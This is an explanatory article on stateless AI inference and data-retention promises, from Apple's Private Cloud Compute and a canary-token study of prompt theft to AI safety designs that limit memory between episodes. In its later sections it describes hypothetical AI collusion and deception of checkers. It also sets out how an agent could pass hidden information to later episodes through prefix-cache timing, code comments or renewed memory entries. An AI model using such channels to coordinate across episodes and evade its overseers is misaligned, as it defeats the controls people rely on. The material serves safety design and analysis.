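
Apple designed Private Cloud Compute to carry no information from one conversation to the next, unlike memory features. The service handles requests from iPhones, iPads and Macs that need a larger model than the device can run. Apple's description of the service, *Private Cloud Compute*, lists "stateless computation on personal user data" as the first of five requirements. Under this requirement, the servers may use a person's data only to answer the request. Nobody else may see the data, including Apple's staff, and none of it may remain after the response, even in logs.

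This requirement differs from noninterference. Suppose a server copies every prompt to a log that no later answer draws on. Later users get the same answers and delays as they would without the log, so the service can be stateless in content and timing while breaking Apple's rule. Conversely, a server that deletes everything meets Apple's rule, but it fails the timing test if it makes users queue behind one another.

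### How Apple enforces the promise

End-to-end encryption, as in Apple's iMessage, prevents the operator from reading what its users send. A cloud model can't work that way because it needs the request in readable form. Apple therefore limits what the machine that decrypts the request can do. Suppose someone asks their phone to summarize a medical letter, and the phone needs the larger cloud model.

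1. The phone gets a list of available servers. Each has an attestation, a statement signed by its hardware that identifies the software it is running. The phone accepts only servers whose software appears in a public log.
2. The phone encrypts the letter for those servers alone. The machines that route the traffic don't have the keys to read it.
3. The request travels through a relay run by another company, which hides the phone's network address. It also includes a single-use credential that doesn't identify the user, so an attacker who controls one server can't direct a particular person's requests to it.
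4. The server decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns the summary and deletes the data.
5. Whenever the server restarts, its security processor, the Secure Enclave, replaces the random key that encrypts the disk and keeps no copy of the old one. Anything still on the disk becomes unreadable.

Ordinary cloud services let engineers log in to a running server and inspect it. During an outage, an engineer could easily copy customers' prompts by accident. Apple left remote login and debugging tools out of these servers, and they can't load new code while running. They also have no general-purpose logging, and only log entries and measurements that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine. According to SecurityWeek, Apple has released the source code of the program that filters the logs, and pays between $50,000 and $1 million for flaws that compromise the system.

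The public log lets outsiders check these claims. Apple can't remove a software release from the log without detection, and it publishes the software within 90 days of logging it. A phone may therefore send data to software that researchers can't inspect for up to three months. If they then find that it secretly kept prompts, Apple can't deny having run it, but the discovery comes too late to protect those prompts. The attestation also identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of bugs.

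Ernst & Young (2025) reviewed Apple's controls over provisioning, the process of preparing servers for use, for the year to July 31, 2025. Provisioning matters for the attestation because a phone relies on certificates issued during the process, but the review did not test whether a server deletes a prompt.

### What may remain in memory

Replacing the disk key does not erase the KV cache, which is in working memory while the model writes its answer. To clear the cache, Apple relies on the inference program to delete a request's data once the request is finished. As a second safeguard, Apple periodically recycles the address spaces that handle user data, discarding a program's whole region of memory and starting with a new one. This limits the harm from data that the program has kept by mistake.

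Apple recycles the memory "periodically", which implies that several requests can use the same region between recyclings. Cloudflare's customers received other people's text because a faulty request read unerased pages of memory. A similar bug at Apple could expose data left by earlier requests since the last recycling, unless "deletes" means overwriting the data rather than just marking the memory as free.

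Apple also promises that "no user data is retained in any form after the response is returned". This rules out keeping a prefix cache that contains anyone's letter, because the stored keys and values can be turned back into text and are therefore a form of the letter. Apple could still keep the keys and values of its own standard instructions, which contain nothing from users. If the service works as described, it should carry no user content from one request to the next, though its response times can still depend on other users' requests because users share machines.

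Apple can keep its promise to retain nothing from users' requests only if it doesn't also train the model on them. *PCC* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that training retains data even if the original prompt is deleted. Apple's description covers only inference, which means running a finished model.

### Private Cloud Compute in 2026 and Google's version

At first the service ran only on Apple's own chips in Apple's data centers. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that some of the work would move to Google Cloud, on Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. The new models use technology from Google's Gemini. All five requirements stay the same. Because Google owns the added equipment, Apple keeps a ledger of it that nobody can alter unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, the attestation depends on at least two independent hardware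 vendors. Programs that several users share run only briefly before Apple restarts them. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a summer preview.

The Intel processors use TDX, a form of confidential computing in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. In September, The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reported an attack on this protection and on AMD's equivalent. An attacker who controls the server and fits a device to its memory modules can replace newer encrypted data with an older copy. The attack targets the processors, not Apple's service in particular. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It also hides which server will handle a person's request, which makes a physical attack on one machine less useful.

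Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Pixel phones use it for features such as summaries of recordings, according to Google's *Private AI Compute*. The phone checks an attestation before connecting. The model runs on Google's own AI chips, and no one has administrative access to the work in progress.

Accounts of how long Google keeps the data differ slightly. InfoQ (2025) quotes Google as saying it keeps the data "only as long as needed to fulfill the user's query", while The Hacker News (2025) says the service discards it when the user's session ends. A session may include several queries, so the second version would allow the service to keep a prefix cache between the turns of one conversation.

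NCC Group (2025), a security firm, reviewed the design for Google. Among other things, it checked whether private data could escape in a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program crashes. A dump could preserve a prompt that normal deletion would have removed. The firm notes that some parts of its review, including the work on crash dumps, had limited coverage of a few components.

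### Moving the conversation to the user's device

A server that deletes everything after each response has no record of earlier turns when the user asks a follow-up question. A request to Private Cloud Compute consists of a prompt, a choice of model and the model's settings, so anything the model needs from earlier turns has to be in the prompt. The user's device can store the conversation and resend all of it with each request.

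The server also has no record to check the history it receives against. A modified device could send back answers that the model never gave, and the model would continue from them.

Resending the text is cheap, but processing it again is not. Let the first prompt have $L$ tokens, each later question $u$ tokens and each answer $a$ tokens. The prompt at turn $n$ has $L+(n-1)(u+a)$ tokens, so over $N$ turns a server without a prefix cache has to process

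$$NL+(u+a)\,\frac{N(N-1)}{2}$$

prompt tokens. With a cache, it processes only the first prompt and the new questions, which is $L+(N-1)u$. The answers' keys and values are already there from when the model wrote them.

Suppose the law firm begins with its 5,000-token contract request and asks nine more questions of 100 tokens each, and every answer is 300 tokens long. The server processes 68,000 prompt tokens without a cache and 5,900 with one. Including the 3,000 tokens the model generates in either case, the server does about eight times as much arithmetic without the cache. Over twenty turns, the prompt tokens come to 176,000 without a cache and 6,900 with one, because the number of resent tokens grows with the square of the number of turns.

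The delay depends on the model. Addagada's 7-billion-parameter model took roughly 0.055 milliseconds per prompt token. At that speed, the extra work adds about 3.4 seconds over the ten turns, including half a second on the last, which most users would tolerate. At the 0.45 milliseconds per token that Song and colleagues estimated for a 70-billion-parameter model, it adds 28 seconds in total, including nearly 4 seconds on the last turn, which most users would notice.

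The device could in theory store the keys and values too, and upload them so the server doesn't have to recompute them. With Llama 3.1 8B, it would have to upload 655 MB for the contract instead of 20 KB of text. At 100 megabits per second, that would take about 52 seconds, far longer than processing the contract again.

A provider could instead keep a separate cache for each conversation and delete it when the conversation ends. But the server can't detect whether a lawyer has finished or only paused, so it would need a time limit, and the contract would stay in its memory until that limit expired.

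### Zero data retention

Most providers use ordinary servers rather than building special ones, and promise not to routinely keep prompts and answers after processing a request. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer this arrangement, called "zero data retention" (ZDR), to business customers. Kang (2026) objects in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* that these arrangements state a policy but give customers no evidence that the software follows it.

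These promises also leave some room for caches. On OpenAI's older models, for instance, a prefix can stay cached for up to an hour even under a no-retention contract. A promise not to store prompts could be read as allowing this, because the cache holds no text, but Apple's wording, "in any form", could not. A law firm negotiating such a contract would benefit from having it name the cache and its maximum lifetime, particularly if a 24-hour cache is available, since that could still hold data from Monday's documents on Tuesday morning.

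The gateway OpenRouter labels some providers' endpoints (the addresses at which they offer a particular model) as zero data retention, meaning they keep nothing, and a customer can ask it to use only those. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a news summary in Chinese, warns that this setting is easy to confuse with another, which excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that only keep it.

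Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both faced public disputes in September 2026 over what customer data their systems had accessed and kept.

### Two million planted secrets

HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, tested such promises from outside. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained canary tokens, which are unique web links and login credentials, including keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud. If a person or program opened a link or tried a key, the team knew which prompt they had read. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported three break-ins at providers, further theft of prompts, and retention settings that were ignored.

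The break-ins went on for months, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them. In the largest break-in, attackers took every request that the team sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Those requests never had a KV cache, so the attackers must have copied them on arrival, and shorter cache lifetimes would not have prevented it.

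In the other two cases, some of the stolen requests were marked for zero data retention. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore as writing that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside."

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On a marketplace where the cheapest seller gets each request, some sellers turned on logging and collected the prompts. One of them, using a Mac on a home connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them. A key that this seller tested had come through a different gateway, which was sending some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. When a request passes through several companies, the first company's retention promise doesn't bind the others, and each company can read the whole prompt.

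A Chinese AI lab that Dragos doesn't name opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. It opened links from about two thirds of the requests marked as no data collection or zero data retention. The same program opened links from prompts the team sent to American companies hosting the lab's models.

MiniMax, a Chinese developer, responded to OpenRouter's findings on November 24. It said its security monitoring had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in a log and visited some of them, including addresses from requests marked for zero retention. MiniMax has switched this off for the routes it identified and deleted the addresses. It found no other disclosure to third parties in the requests it examined. A company can break a promise to keep nothing through a security tool, even if nobody decided to collect customers' data.

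The clearest evidence of storage came 24 days after the team sent a prompt containing a secret link. Someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have had access to a stored copy of the prompt.

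The test is one-sided. A key that somebody uses proves that somebody read the prompt, but an unused key doesn't prove the opposite. Suppose a provider leaks one prompt in a hundred and the thief tries one stolen key in ten. Each planted key then has a one in a thousand chance of being used, and the chance that at least one of $n$ keys raises an alarm is

$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

This is 63% for 1,000 keys and 99% for 5,000. A provider that secretly keeps every prompt but never opens a link would pass with any number of keys. The thefts also didn't change anyone's answers, so a test of noninterference between customers would have missed them.

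OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced on November 22 that the gateway had removed three providers and taken the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It now plans to run similar tests continuously and check whether providers forward requests to other companies, and it will require evidence before an endpoint can regain the label. This is a considerable improvement on relying on the provider's word, but the tests detect stolen data only if someone uses it, so they can't certify that an endpoint keeps nothing.

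### When protected machines fail

Some smaller companies sell the kind of hardware protection that Apple uses, and two of them had break-ins in the same autumn. According to Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, one was Phala, apparently among the three providers that OpenRouter removed. The attackers got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment and reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller argues that the hardware should have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

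NEAR AI was attacked even though its protection was on. The company runs open models inside encrypted environments and publishes the code and settings. Its engine, SGLang, has an administrative function for updating a model's weights that can run incoming data as code. Operators are supposed to put a password on this function, but NEAR AI's settings never included one. The only remaining barrier was the company's proxy, the program that receives outside requests, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through. Miller dates the attack to between November 6 and 8, 2026.

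The intruder was then running code inside the environment, where prompts have to be readable for the model to work. NEAR AI said that on November 8 the intruder could have observed requests in progress on that server, including those in confidential mode. It explained that confidential computing protects data from the company and the machine's owner, but not from a flaw in the software running inside the environment. Apple's ban on loading new code into a running server is meant to prevent this kind of attack.

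The same intruder also reached 18 AI agents on an older system without this protection, and took their chat histories, settings and logs. On the confidential server, according to NEAR AI, the exposure was limited to requests passing through at the time, so keeping nothing reduced what the intruder could take, though it didn't prevent the break-in.

How much it helps depends on how soon someone notices. If a service receives $r$ prompts a day and keeps each for $T$ days, an intruder who can read its stores for $D$ days gets about

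$$r\,(T+D)$$

prompts. For a break-in that lasts one day, the total is 31 days' worth with 30-day storage and one day's worth with none. If the break-in lasts 100 days, the totals are 130 and 100, so deleting everything at once saves less than a quarter. An hour-long cache adds little in either case. The providers in Moore's experiment didn't notice the thefts for months, so a faster way of detecting intruders would have protected more prompts than a stricter retention rule.

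NEAR AI's published settings gave outsiders a chance to find the weakness. Reviewers at teemoon, which makes an app for the service, noted in August that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected those functions. They missed the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Miller describes a similar failure at Venice, a reseller whose encrypted service left the key for encrypting answers outside the encryption, so Venice's own server could have substituted another key and read the answers. Volunteers had done four reviews of the code since March, one of them by Miller, without noticing the flaw.

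Apple offers the people who inspect its software more than these companies do, including large rewards and tools for running a copy of the server on a Mac. Miller knows of no reward program covering private inference at the smaller providers, and of only one professional audit of the software they share. OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference too. An attestation will let its customers check which program receives their prompts, but they will still depend on someone having read that program carefully.

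## What stored state means for AI designed to start fresh each time

People who want an AI service to keep nothing usually want privacy, but some researchers want advanced AI to forget for safety reasons. A system that remembers earlier tasks could pursue a plan across many of them, or learn how to mislead the people who check its work. The researchers' proposals restrict memory in different ways, so a cache that would undermine one may be harmless to another.

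### Limiting what an AI knows about people

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls for more research on AI that doesn't model people. In its main example, a powerful AI designs a city's transit system, and people check the design before it is built. If the AI can predict what people approve of, its design may pass because it is good or because it suits the checkers' blind spots. The checkers' approval is better evidence that the design is good if the AI knows a lot about transit but little about people.

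They also worry that a programming error could reverse the sign of the AI's objective, making it seek the opposite of what its developers intended. That would be much worse if the objective described human preferences than if it described an abstract puzzle. A system that predicts people accurately also needs little modification to manipulate them.

Their argument sets no rule about memory between episodes. An AI that forgot everything after each task could still know a great deal about people from its training, as any chat model does. But a store of past conversations adds knowledge of the particular people who use and check the system. *PromptPET* (2026) describes how AI products now turn such stores into profiles of a user's interests, goals and beliefs, which some services let users transfer to other applications. Even without a store, a task reveals something about whoever set it, as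 *Thoughts on Human Models* acknowledges.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) is much less worried about this kind of knowledge. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that each perform limited tasks. A translation service needs broad knowledge of the world, including people's motives, but still only translates. Models of what people approve of could even improve safety by flagging objectionable plans from other systems.

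### Forgetting earlier episodes

Drexler recommends restricting AI systems' memory to prevent collusion. Suppose a company asks one AI for a plan and several others to criticize it. If the same systems meet repeatedly and can observe one another's behaviour, they have more opportunity to cooperate in deceiving the company. Drexler therefore recommends fixed copies that remember nothing, so each makes a single decision without knowing about earlier ones. Developers can still train the next version on the pooled experience of many copies. The restriction applies to the running copy, and an operator can enforce it by restarting the system from a saved checkpoint.

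Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a stricter rule for a system they call Scientist AI, which estimates how likely an answer is to be true and has no goals of its own. They argue that pursuing a goal requires a persistent state, because the system has to keep track of which outcome it prefers. Scientist AI should therefore keep no memory between queries. Each query gets a "fresh instance", and two identical queries get the same result, which amounts to noninterference in content.

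The design now includes some state outside the predictor. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) gives a formal argument that the predictor can forecast what agents will do without becoming an agent itself. Its training never uses the effects of a deployed prediction as a reward. If the whole system needs to act, separate software called a scaffold provides the agency, within limits set by guardrails. According to *AI Safety* (2026), the scaffold receives a goal, develops a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch. To carry out a multi-step plan, it has to store the goal and its progress, even if the predictor starts fresh at every step.

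LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, presents this work as a safety case in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The argument covers agency that might arise inside the predictor, but it doesn't rule out using the predictor as part of an agent. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports that Bengio believes such an agent can keep the predictor's safety guarantees, while critics doubt that the approach would be that sound in practice.

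### Remembering without planning ahead

Having no information from earlier episodes is different from having no incentive to affect later ones. Let $r_i$ be the reward in episode $i$ and $h$ the history before it. An AI that plans ahead chooses its actions to maximize the first expected value below. A "myopic" AI maximizes the second:

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i+r_{i+1}+r_{i+2}+\cdots\mid h]\qquad\text{or}\qquad \mathbb{E}[r_i\mid h]$$

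Both depend on $h$. A myopic assistant at the law firm could remember which clauses the partners rejected last week and use that to earn a better rating today, but it would gain nothing from drafting today's contract in a way that makes next week's work easier.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) uses this distinction in a design called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in observations and rewards. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards to zero. By the time BoMAI's answers can affect the outside world, its rewards for the episode are final, so gaining power outside can't increase them.

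BoMAI keeps its whole history across episodes and, at the start of each one, selects the model of the world that is most probable given that history. It also learns from a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes, but less often over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. Resetting its memory after each episode would prevent this learning.

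The sealed room may not be enough, because the computer stores the rewards in its memory. BoMAI might learn to predict the stored number instead of the reward the operator typed. It would then have a reason to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the number. To discourage this, Cohen and colleagues favour world models that need little memory during an episode, because they assume that tracking outside events takes more. They prove that if this preference is strong enough, BoMAI will probably settle on models that give it no reason to interfere outside the room. The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. The algorithm requires far too much computation to run.

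Another design removes the incentive by hiding some answers. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) considers an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions. Publishing an oracle's forecast can make it come true. In the paper's experiment with 26 fictional companies, a company that would earn $p$ without a forecast earns $0.7p+0.6o$ if the oracle publishes the forecast $o$. For $p=6$, publishing 6 raises the profit to 7.8, while publishing 10.5 raises it to exactly 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore have a reason to say 10.5.

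Their "counterfactual oracle" earns rewards only in occasional "erasure" episodes, when nobody reads its answer:

$$R=I_E\,S(F,o)$$

Here $I_E$ is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the true outcome, and $S$ is a score such as $-(F-o)^2$, which is highest on average when $o$ is the expected value of $F$. The best forecast is now 6, the profit if nobody reads it. A small neural network learned from its erasure episodes to make such forecasts, so this oracle also uses information from the past.

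After an erasure, the operator must not put the same question to a second oracle, because the first could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer. The operator therefore needs a record of which questions led to an erasure, even if the oracle doesn't need one.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the incentive disappears because what happens in the actual world no longer affects the oracle's reward. In a later variant, described in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the model the oracle uses for planning.

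| Design | Information from earlier episodes | Reason to affect later episodes |
|---|---|---|
| AI without human models | No rule, but little knowledge of people | No rule |
| Drexler's fixed copies | None in a running copy; pooled for training | Little, because tasks are limited |
| Counterfactual oracle | Lessons from erasure episodes | None, if the reward works as intended |
| BoMAI | The whole history | None, once its world model is suitable |
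| Scientist AI (2025) | None between queries | None intended |
| Scientist AI with a scaffold (2026) | None intended in the predictor; the scaffold keeps a goal and a plan | The scaffold can act towards its goal |

### Which stores bring back the past

If a design forbids information from earlier episodes, those episodes must not affect the content of later ones. Whether a store meets this requirement depends on how it affects the model's input.

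Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In exact arithmetic, the keys and values that a prefix-cache hit supplies are the ones the server would have computed from $x$ anyway, so

$$P(y\mid x,h)=p(y\mid x)$$

whatever $h$ is. A prompt can match only text that it already contains. If another lawyer's request left the supply contract in the cache, a new request can use those numbers only by including the contract itself, so the hit tells the model nothing new.

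This argument holds only for exact prefixes. It fails for systems such as CachePrune, whose reused passages can carry traces of the text that preceded them in an earlier prompt.

A retrieval store of past conversations changes the prompt. If $r(x,h)$ is the text it retrieves, the model receives $x$ and $r(x,h)$ together:

$$P(y\mid x,h)=p\bigl(y\mid x+r(x,h)\bigr)$$

When retrieved text is added to a model's input, the answer can depend on anything in that text. On a hit, a semantic cache gives the user an answer from an earlier episode without running the model, so the model receives no information from that episode. If the user is an AI agent, though, the answer becomes part of its next input.

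| Store | What a hit gives the model | Content test | Timing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prefix cache | Nothing new | Passes in exact arithmetic | Fails |
| Semantic cache | Nothing, because the model doesn't run | Fails | Fails |
| Tool-result cache | The result of an earlier call | Fails if a new call would return something else | Fails |
| Store of past conversations | Text from earlier episodes | Fails | Fails |
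| Fixed reference library | Text that doesn't depend on earlier use | Passes | Passes, without a shared cache |

A timing leak matters more for BoMAI than for Scientist AI. It doesn't break Scientist AI's rule, since the predictor's output stays the same. BoMAI relies on no information leaving the room before the episode ends. If it ran on a shared cloud server, its prompts could change other customers' waiting times while it was still earning rewards. Cohen and colleagues avoid this by specifying a local computer with no outside connection.

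For the counterfactual oracle, a cache could reveal an answer that was supposed to stay hidden. A semantic cache might give it to the next person who asks the same question. A prefix cache that stores replies could reveal it to someone who knows the question and measures the response times for a few guesses, since the experiment had only 26 companies with whole-number profits. An erasure has to cover both caches as well as the operator's screen.

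### How much information can get through

A yes-or-no membership probe gives at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if both answers were equally likely beforehand. If one candidate text in a hundred is in the cache, even a perfect probe gives an average of 0.08 bits. A count of cached tokens can give more because it shows where the match ended. For a 5,000-token prompt in blocks of 64, the count has 79 possible values, so it can give up to about 6.3 bits.

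Retrieved text can carry far more. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a passage of 1,000 tokens carries at most

$$1{,}000\times\log_2 128{,}000\approx 17{,}000\text{ bits}$$

Ordinary text is predictable, so a real passage carries much less information, but still thousands of times as much as one probe. Retrieval also puts the text directly into the model's prompt, while the information from a probe goes to whoever measures the delay.

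An AI agent could use cache timing to pass information from one episode to the next if it had a clock and could send requests to a server whose prefix cache is shared between episodes. In the first episode, it would send some of ten particular texts and leave out the rest. In the next, it would time a request for each of the ten to tell which were cached, recovering ten bits. The copies of the model running in the two episodes would have to choose the same ten texts without communicating, which might be possible because they are the same model. A separate cache salt for each episode would prevent the episodes from sharing cache entries.

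A few bits can be enough to coordinate a plan, such as whether to cooperate or wait. Armstrong and O'Rourke see a similar danger in their other design, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. Even if a 5-bit answer is safe, an operator who combines answers from two oracles could get any of 1,024 messages, some of which may be dangerous. So they require the operator to check and reward one oracle's answer before consulting the next, and each oracle should care only about the reward for its own answer.

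Faults can remove these limits. Rounding lets earlier traffic change the wording of an answer, although a model could get little information from this without the answer it would otherwise have written for comparison. The Cloudflare bug was far more serious because, in the example of a 700,000-token prompt, the model could read almost 700,000 tokens left by other requests, or up to about 12 million bits at 17 bits per token. A prefix cache always holds this much information, and only correct software keeps it out of the wrong prompt.

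### Records outside the service

An AI can also leave information for a later episode in the outside world. Suppose a coding agent writes a comment in a company's code on Monday, and a new instance reads the code on Tuesday. The service could delete everything it stored in between and still pass the noninterference test, because the test compares histories for the same query $x$, and here the history has become part of $x$.

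Bengio and colleagues warn that a hidden agent might reconstruct its situation from information in the question. To guard against this, they propose not mentioning the AI in the question or, if that isn't possible, asking about a hypothetical world in which the AI has no influence. They also point out that anyone who feeds the system's outputs and new observations back into its next query can turn it into an agent.

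An AI may not need to read such a record. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies learners that improve their results by changing the data or situations they will face later. A news recommender, for example, can become more accurate by making its readers' interests easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the training method doesn't lead the learner to act on it.

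One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. It can't observe that move, and its training method counts only the immediate reward:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately but loses a full point on the next turn. A myopic learner should therefore defect, and with a basic training method it did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with slightly altered copies of the best. Learners that happened to cooperate began their next turn in a better position and scored higher, so the process copied them. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate with their future selves, although each one was still trained to maximize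 only its immediate reward.

A third method, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from experience, failed in three of five runs without any such selection. The learner usually repeated its last move, so most of its experience came from defecting after it had defected, worth −0.5, or cooperating after it had cooperated, worth 0. Its estimates could therefore count the benefit of having cooperated last time as a benefit of cooperating now.

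Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that each one's investment benefited another learner. This reduced cooperation to nearly the original level in most versions of the game, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training raised accuracy faster and changed readers' interests faster and further.

These were very small models that kept learning as they played, so a frozen language model might not do the same. Still, the results show that removing memory and rewarding only the present may not be enough if a wider selection process favours long-term results. A developer who repeatedly keeps the model version that performs best over a month of deployment is running such a process, even if every conversation starts fresh.

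### The case for keeping a memory

Forgetting makes AI less useful. *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) treats statelessness as a weakness, because a model won't recall its earlier commitments unless someone puts them back into the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent without memory can't reuse a successful strategy or learn from a mistake.

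*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) tested how well AI systems keep track of facts that change over time. Without memory, the overall score was 0.006, as expected for a test that requires knowledge of earlier events. The score was 0.130 with embedding search and 0.277 for one model that received the history directly in its prompt. The low scores with memory suggest that current stores provide only part of the benefit their supporters hope for.

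A stronger safety argument for stores is that people can inspect them. An operator can search a database of conversations for a client's name, read each matching entry and delete it. If a developer trains a model on those conversations, their effects spread across billions of weights, and nobody can simply look up which ones hold a particular fact. A ban on stores might therefore reduce safety if developers responded by training on users' conversations more often.

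This advantage depends on how well the operator manages the store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems with persistent memory, lists five properties such a system should preserve. For example, deleting an entry should also delete whatever the system derived from it, and a note restricted to one user or task shouldn't become available to others. The system should also record where each entry came from and let operators undo that entry's effects. An agent that resets after each episode satisfies all five "vacuously", because it has no stored state to manage. The survey found more research on collecting and retrieving information than on controlling or deleting it.

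Someone reading the entries may also miss a problem, since the planted entries in the MINJA experiments looked ordinary. Frozen weights are hard to read too, but they don't change after testing, so if answers never depend on history, a developer who tests a question before release learns how the same model will answer it a year later. A growing store makes testing harder because the developer would have to anticipate every history that users might create.

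### Fixed libraries, resets and expiry

A fixed reference library provides some of the benefit without carrying anything between episodes. The retrieved text is $r(x)$ instead of $r(x,h)$, so the system always retrieves the same passages for the same question. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent that searches 847 passages from thirteen legal instruments. Its developers built the index once, and the agent records nothing about individual cases.

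Even this agent keeps its latest compliance score in the program until the next assessment overwrites it. Any step that read the score before then would get the previous case's result. Nobody designed the score as a memory, so a reset that cleared only the agent's official stores would miss it.

A library passes the test only as long as it stays fixed. If staff add last month's conversations, the system can draw on history again. The operator should treat each new edition like a new version of the model and test it before use. A fixed library can also contain a great deal about people, so keeping it fixed doesn't address Kumar and Garrabrant's concern.

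A per-episode store holds the AI's notes and files while it works on a task and is then deleted. This suits long projects better than a fixed library, but the deletion has to cover every place the AI can write. Restoring the whole machine from a checkpoint, as Drexler suggests, is safer than searching for things to delete, though it won't remove an email the AI has already sent.

The operator also has to decide when an episode ends. BoMAI's episodes have a time limit. An operator could run an agent for a year, call that one episode, and technically satisfy the definition, but the agent would have a year to pursue a plan.

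Expiry dates give weaker protection. If entries last a day, today's answer can still depend on yesterday's conversation. An AI that can write to the store can also copy an old note into a new entry before it expires. If a daily task does this successfully 99% of the time, the note has a 74% chance of surviving for 30 days:

$$0.99^{30}\approx 0.74$$

Stored information expires if nobody renews it. To stop an AI from passing notes to later episodes, the operator has to prevent each episode from reading what earlier ones wrote, or wait until every entry has expired before starting the next episode.
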